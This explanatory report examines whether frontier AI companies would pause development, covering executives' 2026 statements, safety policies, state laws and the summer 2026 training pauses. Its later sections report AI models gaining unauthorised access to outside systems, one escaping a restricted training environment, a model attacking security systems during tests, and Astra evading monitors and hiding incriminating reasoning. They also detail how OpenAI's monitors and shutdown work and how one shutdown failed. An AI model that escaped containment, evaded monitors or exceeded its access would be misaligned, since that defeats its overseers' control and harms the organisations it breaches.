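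Late in the essay, in part of one sentence, Hassabis writes that if the situation became serious enough, the arrangement could be tightened, up to and including "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He does not say who would deem it necessary, what evidence they would need, how much development would slow or for how long. He wrote only of a slowdown, though Semafor reported the essay as a call for a potential mandated pause.

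At Davos, Hassabis made a pause conditional on every other company being willing. Under his proposed standards body, a regulator would decide instead, and all the designated companies would slow down at once, so none would have to trust a rival to go first. The plan is weakest with foreign developers. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, but the sanction he describes is exclusion from the American market, so a Chinese company that did not sell there could ignore the tests and keep training. He hopes the American body would lead to shared international standards, but he has not said what Google DeepMind would do in the meantime.

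Hassabis told Axios, in an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he wanted the watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of 2026. He had briefed the Trump administration and other company leaders before publishing his essay, and said the company leaders agreed at a high level. The essay is a policy proposal, and its support for a coordinated slowdown does not commit Google to anything.

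### The employees' statement

Altman began talking about pacing the same month, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause some of its own training. On a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against each new level of ability. He was giving an opinion, and he did not make it conditional on what other companies did.

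At the end of July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its page eventually listed 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

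*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes the signatories' statement as a request to prepare for future coordination, and as evidence that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow. The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate to slow the race because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

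By signing, Amodei publicly said he wants the means to pace development. He did not say what Anthropic would do once those means existed, so the June post is still the better guide to what the company would do.

### Nine hours in September

Pressure on the companies increased in early September. In a letter dated September 4 and published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the frontier companies to work together. Pachocki wrote in a blog post that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). An Anthropic researcher then resigned and publicly warned of the technology's dangers.

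Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps and said Anthropic would take the first alone and at once, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry, and some forms of it are "legally challenging" without government support. The third step needs governments, including authoritarian ones.

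Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI could improve itself would be harder still. But he argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent.

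The other chief executives replied the same weekend. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories set aside years of feuds to endorse a slower pace within nine hours.

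None of them endorsed a pause, since the essay they were agreeing with had not asked for one. Musk offered only his three words and did not say what his company would do. Altman was more specific, calling the evaluators a "great idea" and promising that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which fits poorly with the view that companies can do little until the government acts.

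The only commitment Anthropic made that weekend was to let the outside evaluators watch its work, however fast that work goes. The company has since begun working with them.

After the weekend, Michael Trazzi, an organiser of Stop the AI Race, noted that Amodei and Altman had asked for government intervention and that the federal government had not answered. The group therefore called another march, this time ending at San Francisco's City Hall, to ask the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within the city.

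### "Infeasible and undesirable"

In November Amodei rejected the marchers' demand, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The statement in brackets is stronger than anything in the June post because it does not depend on what other companies do. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would stop alone if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would judge that itself, and Amodei does not say what evidence would convince it. It is also unclear whether the phrase refers to all three of his reasons or only to the last.

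The rest of the sentence is harder to reconcile with the June post. Amodei writes that he "continues" to think a pause undesirable, so he does not regard this as a change of mind. In June the company may have been discussing a temporary, verified pause among frontier developers, while in November he may have meant an open-ended halt to AI development in general. Someone can also consistently want the option of a pause and hope never to use it. Yet two of his three reasons are much weaker against a pause that everyone joins. If China stopped as well, and inspectors could confirm it, no authoritarian state would build stronger AI first. A temporary pause would delay the benefits of stronger AI without losing them, and people would keep the benefits of existing AI throughout.

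Anthropic has not withdrawn the June post, in which the company said it would probably join a pause if everyone else stopped. Its chief executive has since said that pausing is a bad idea. A rival would have to decide which statement to rely on, and the later one gives it less reason to stop in the hope that Anthropic would follow.

### Could they just stop?

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the employees' statement, saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* says this criticism stings because the signatories included the people who set the pace. The companies reply, as Amodei did at Davos and Favaro and Clark did in June, that a developer that stopped alone would lose its place to a less cautious one. Amodei added in November that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or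 "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

This reply is a reasonable defence against the demand for a full stop, but it is less convincing as a reason for a company to do nothing alone. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and its November training delay without any agreement from its competitors, so small unilateral slowdowns are evidently feasible. How large one could be before it did more harm than good depends on the size of the company's lead and on who is behind it, and the companies have not published an estimate.

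Nolan reports that some observers wondered whether Anthropic's warnings were meant to stir up hype, since the company had filed confidential papers for a stock offering, at a valuation of $965 billion, the week before its June post. Describing a product as almost too powerful to build may well attract investors, but saying that the company might stop building it may also put them off. The timing alone doesn't show which effect Anthropic expected. The suspicion fits OpenAI less well, since OpenAI said in September that it would hold off going public that year while it continued its safety work.

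Another objection is regulatory capture, the charge that leading companies want rules only they can afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" before the June post, and the company rejects the description. The Next Web calls it a charge rather than a proven motive, and says it follows every safety letter from the large laboratories. Hassabis's plan would exempt models from start-ups and universities that fall short of the frontier, so the rules would not keep small companies out of the market. But the industry would supply most of the money, and the leading companies would advise on the first tests that a newcomer had to pass once its models could compete with theirs. A joint pause could protect the leaders more directly, because it would preserve their lead while they kept selling their existing models.

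| Speaker | Date | Condition | What would stop | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, to Bloomberg | January 2026 | All other big AI companies pause, and the world agrees on minimum standards | Development of bigger models | Nothing; he said what he would advocate |
| Amodei, at Davos | January 2026 | China cannot buy advanced chips, or an agreement with it is enforceable | Nothing named; development would slow | Nothing; an opinion |
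| Anthropic | June 2026 | Others at or near the frontier, in several countries, stop on the same terms and can prove it | Frontier development, temporarily, or it would slow | Nothing; a conditional statement of what the company expects to do |
| Hassabis, essay | July 2026 | A US-led standards body exists and a slowdown is judged necessary | Nothing named; Frontier Labs would slow | Nothing; a policy proposal |
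| Altman, on a podcast | July 2026 | None stated | Nothing named; development may have to slow | Nothing; an opinion |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | The US government supports work on the tools | Nothing yet | Nothing; a request |
| Amodei, first essay | September 2026 | None for evaluators; other companies and governments for the rest | No training; capabilities would rise more slowly | Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators |
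| Altman | September 2026 | None stated | Nothing named; development would slow | A public promise to admit evaluators |
| Musk | September 2026 | None stated | Nothing named | Nothing; an opinion |
| Hassabis, on Amodei's essay | September 2026 | The details need refining | Nothing named; development would slow | Nothing; an opinion |
| Amodei, second essay | November 2026 | Anthropic stops believing that AI can be built safely | Anthropic's AI development | Nothing; Anthropic would judge its own condition |

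## What do the companies' written commitments oblige them to do?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. None of these policies obliges a company to pause because its rivals have paused. Anthropic once promised to stop, with narrow exceptions, whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay a dangerous model only in situations that depend on its competitors. The companies can rewrite these policies, but California now penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework, and New York will do so from January 2027.

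### How a frontier safety policy works

The company first names a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Staff then test new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous answers and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights. The policies differ most on what happens if the safeguards are missing. A strict policy forbids the company to release the model, or even to continue training it, until the safeguards are ready.

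At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for development or release to go ahead. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. If the two executives justify going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose the same dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. The trust can also order an outside review and must approve the reviewer. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound, and nobody outside the company can use the policy to force it to stop development or release.

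### From a promise to pause to version 3

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the next set in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

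The promise always had exceptions. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Under a broader footnote added later, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, but it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. People still disagree about how unilateral the promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter quotes an earlier description of such policies, in which developers would delay "if needed". The commenter thinks it would be odd to assume this had an unwritten exception for when other developers did not delay.

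On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from a more demanding set of recommendations for the industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It says the old policy limited the risk from its own models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic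 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME, more bluntly, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

This policy reflects the fear of stopping alone. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before any rival had tested it. In its defence, a promise that a company expects to break under pressure gives the public little protection, and Anthropic was open about the change. It also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

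### When Anthropic must still delay

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The promises to delay are in its appendix on competitors. They apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
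| It has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and it has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
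| Competitors have one or soon will, and at least one of them cannot make that argument | No duty to delay |

The third row is inferred from what the appendix leaves out, and it probably describes the real world best. Lotz reports Amodei saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. It is just as unlikely to have strong evidence about the safeguards of every close competitor. One careless rival would be enough to release it from both promises. Anthropic judges the evidence itself, and it acknowledges that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies. It separately promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but this does not necessarily require it to delay anything in the meantime.

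The appendix could still matter if other developers paused. If they had all verifiably stopped when Anthropic was about to finish a highly capable model, Anthropic would have clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one. It would then have to delay until it could make a strong case for safety. This is less than the conditional pause that campaigners want, because Anthropic could keep building models below the threshold and could resume work on the stronger one once it had made its case, even if everyone else was still paused.

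In April 2026 Anthropic added a reminder that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances. It now writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to the company.

### The threshold that Anthropic declared met

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the policy, this means the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, their effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic had narrowed the definition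 in July to exclude a steady or slowing pace, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic made the declaration on 10 November in a filing for its stock offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed.

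Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. At this stage, the company plans to do ambitious research on security, keep logs of all critical AI development and have other AI systems search them for threats, and test Claude's behaviour systematically. It also wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that a version of that last goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, was completed in October, almost three months early. Anthropic must describe the results in its risk reports and send the reports to an outside reviewer. The recommendations for the industry at this level, which Anthropic does not promise to meet alone, are much stricter. They call for security that can withstand well-resourced attackers and for controls that even a company's chief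 executive could not get around.

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the declaration. On 30 November Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the delay to the next model's pre-training. According to Lotz, Amodei said the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei calls such steps voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. Anthropic has therefore slowed down more than its policy required, as it did when it paused some training during the summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It could reverse any of these steps without breaking the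 policy.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, between the declaration and Amodei's essay, scientists and other public figures called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a joint statement. The Swedish news report *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026) cites the version on the website of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter. According to The Next Web, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

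In an essay published twelve days after the statement, Amodei answers the charge of racing. He says Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", means adopting responsible practices that competitors then copy because they want to attract the same staff and customers. He denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He concedes that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic gives its reasons for dropping the promise in the policy itself.

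The signatories describe the February change accurately. Whether it makes Anthropic unsafe depends partly on what the company is compared with, since its main rivals have also kept the option to respond to competitors.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and automated AI research. In the first version, Google wrote that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold or take other measures, such as more precise tests. Google could therefore choose other measures and carry on. In the September 2025 version, the main check comes before release, when an internal governance body must find the written case for the model's safety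 adequate. Google also extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

In its February 2025 version, Google described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its own change a year later.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, from April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development if a model reaches Critical. It committed to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level, which it had not yet done. This is the clearest duty to stop in any of the three policies, and it applies whoever is in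 the lead. But the Critical threshold is high. One test for self-improvement is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the pace.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An internal safety group advises on such decisions, the company's leaders make them and the board can reverse them. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they secured a board committee's power to halt a release. This gives people inside OpenAI more power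 to stop a release than the policy alone does, but rivals and members of the public cannot use that power.

These clauses let a company relax its standards if its rivals are careless, but they do not oblige it to stop if its rivals stop, as a conditional pause would. Only Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also requires it to take more precautions when others do.

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, and the company is not known to have acted on this clause. A rival could argue from the AGI timetable Amodei gave at Davos that this condition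 had been met. OpenAI would still decide which projects shared its values, and would negotiate the details case by case. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, AI development would not pause, because OpenAI would join another leading developer's work.

### Twelve policies compared

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the policies of twelve companies in December 2025. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria that they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

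Stelling and colleagues think a company's policy should commit it to pause development or deployment if it cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. They include this under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17 percent. A company that combined everyone's best practices would have scored 39 percent in this part, the lowest such figure among the assessment's four parts. Most companies wrote about pausing with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who had the final decision. Several measured their risk against their competitors', which the researchers warn could let the whole industry lower its standards.

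The scores measure what companies put in writing, not how they behave, and other assessors might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic's score predates version 3, which removed the company's broadest promise to pause but added risk reports and more outside review. Anthropic's first place in 2025 is therefore not good evidence that its present commitments are the strongest.

### Seoul and the White House

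Sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, jointly promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that each would publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached them. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

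As written, the Seoul commitment requires a company to stop and makes no exception for competition. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its model has reached them, and the signatories gave nobody the power to enforce the commitment. It is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy. If Anthropic judged the risk from a model intolerable while a careless rival was close behind, the Seoul commitment would require it to stop, but its own policy would let it continue. Anthropic could avoid the contradiction by deciding that the extra risk from its own model was tolerable because the rival's model was dangerous anyway.

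The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, does not require a pause. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies, which include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might one day help to check that a company had paused.

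### Can a company escape by amending its policy?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some published promises legal weight. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false statements about whether it is doing so. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. Vague wording adds to the difficulty, since a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can comply without pausing.

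The law's reach is also limited. Anthropic addresses its duties under SB 53 in separate documents, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the framework that California can enforce. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold, although a company needs only one model above it to count as a frontier developer.

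A developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The change would not excuse an earlier violation, but a company that expected a burdensome commitment to apply soon could lawfully withdraw it first.

Anthropic amended its commitments in convenient ways before SB 53 became law. In 2024, after finishing a round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025 it changed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it put that standard into effect for a new model. Anthropic says that the threats the standard addressed did not warrant such protection. Both explanations may be sound, and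 under SB 53 the company could make similar changes as long as it published its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach. According to The Paypers, from 1 January 2027 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they dropped that ban in later amendments. The ban would have been the closest thing in either state to a duty to hold back a dangerous model, and companies could not have amended it themselves.

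European law goes somewhat further. Developers can show they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code allows them to proceed with a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable. A signatory cannot remove that rule by rewriting its own policy, but it still chooses the criteria for what is acceptable, subject to scrutiny by the EU's AI Office.

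## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their reinforcement learning for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Both kept selling their existing products and continued other research. By early September they had restarted most of the halted work, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused again later that month and resumed within a week of announcing the second pause. These pauses are the closest thing yet to a trial of a capability freeze, although each company paused to make its training safer and still intended to build better models.

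### OpenAI's pauses

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 20 July | The company shuts down a software service that it uses for training, then restores it with restrictions |
| Late July to early August | RL stops for two weeks on the latest models meant for release |
| 7 August | Work on Astra stops wherever it falls short of new security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the two-week halt, by then over, and keeps its largest planned RL run on hold |
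| 28 August | The large run starts again |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra goes on release |
| 20 September | A research model gets out of a restricted training environment |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI announces a second pause |
| 1 October | Training resumes |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that training has resumed |

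The Hugging Face attack led to the first halt. OpenAI has not published the exact dates, but its *Research acceleration* (2026) places the halt after 20 July, when the company found that agents had also compromised its own research computers. The two-week halt was therefore probably over, or nearly over, before staff saw the results that worried them about Astra.

Those results came in early August. On the evening of 6 August, staff concluded they could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For cybersecurity, this roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.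 A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company had also told the Trump administration it planned to delay the release.

This was the first test of OpenAI's written duty to halt development at the Critical level, and the duty turned out to require less than its wording suggests. OpenAI announced the stricter controls at the same time as the finding, so Astra work that already met them could continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) both confirmed that the model was Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release. A company that writes its safeguards while it is still assessing the model may never have to stop completely. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

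The large training run that OpenAI paused was for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not delay the model customers were waiting for. Altman said in August, "We still expect to ship great models soon; this impacts further out releases" (quoted in The Rundown AI's *Pacing comes to the AI frontier*, 2026). When OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

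### The conditions for restarting

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what the company wanted before restarting the large run. Staff would first do smaller training runs and tests to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. The company also required stronger barriers around any code a model writes, tighter limits on internet access, and better evidence throughout training that models were aligned, meaning they behaved as intended and accepted human oversight.

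Of the safeguards for which OpenAI gave a figure, monitoring required the most compute. Detectors check a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, or roughly 200 extra chips for every 1,000 running monitored models, though the figure varies widely from one job to another.

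Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI has not said how much the whole pause cost, though it spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment would be enough to resume the run. So an outsider reading the conditions on 18 August could not have predicted that it would resume ten days later, or judged afterwards whether it should have.

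OpenAI's tests of Astra gave mixed evidence about the safeguards. In one test, the company gave models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra had become harder to monitor. It was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

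The new procedures partly failed on 20 September, when OpenAI met its target for noticing a problem but missed its target for stopping it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

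The second pause was broader than the first. It covered training and evaluations of OpenAI's most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. The company decided not to continue training the model that had escaped and planned a new training run instead. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The public learned of the restart three weeks after it happened, from an announcement covered in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

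### Where the computing power went

A pause on one model may move researchers to another. OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of this. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power it gave to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. By these figures, the other models had been using roughly three times as much as Astra-class models, and total RL computing power fell by only about 2 percent.

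OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and that colleagues described doing so. One week of data from one company is too little to show how much useful progress the substitute work produced. Some of it may have been less valuable than the Astra work it replaced, since researchers had not already chosen to do it.

The shutdown of 20 July, by contrast, took down a service that teams relied on, so they could not easily move their work elsewhere, and RL compute dropped sharply while they adapted. A rule against training one model is thus much easier to work around, even without intending to cheat, than a limit on the infrastructure that all the models share. A freeze on named models would have the same weakness, but Scher and colleagues' treaty would avoid it by capping every training run.

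### Anthropic's pause

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its own testing. Anthropic then halted some work on unreleased models, but did not tell the public until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

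| Work on unreleased models | How long it stopped | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests by outside partners | Not stated | Running again under new rules |
| Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests | "Briefly" | Running again |
| Most of the higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Running again with a new detector |
| Some high-risk RL environments | Still stopped | Waiting for staff to review them by hand |
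| Other high-risk RL environments | Still stopped | Waiting for a better version of the detector |

Anthropic stopped training only in the riskier RL environments, which are settings where a model practises tasks. Other RL could continue, and Anthropic did not report stopping any pre-training. For its security tests, it built a detector that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It adapted the detector for RL so that training would not teach models to evade it. It also asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default, check their test environments for weaknesses and watch each run live. Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses were meant to give it time for this work (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

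Anthropic had made a larger change in the spring, before any of these incidents became public. In April it froze all changes to the RL environments for its production models for roughly a month, because staff were building environments faster than anyone could check them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and returned those to use only after repairing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features for a time. Customers may have noticed fewer new features, but the existing products kept running.

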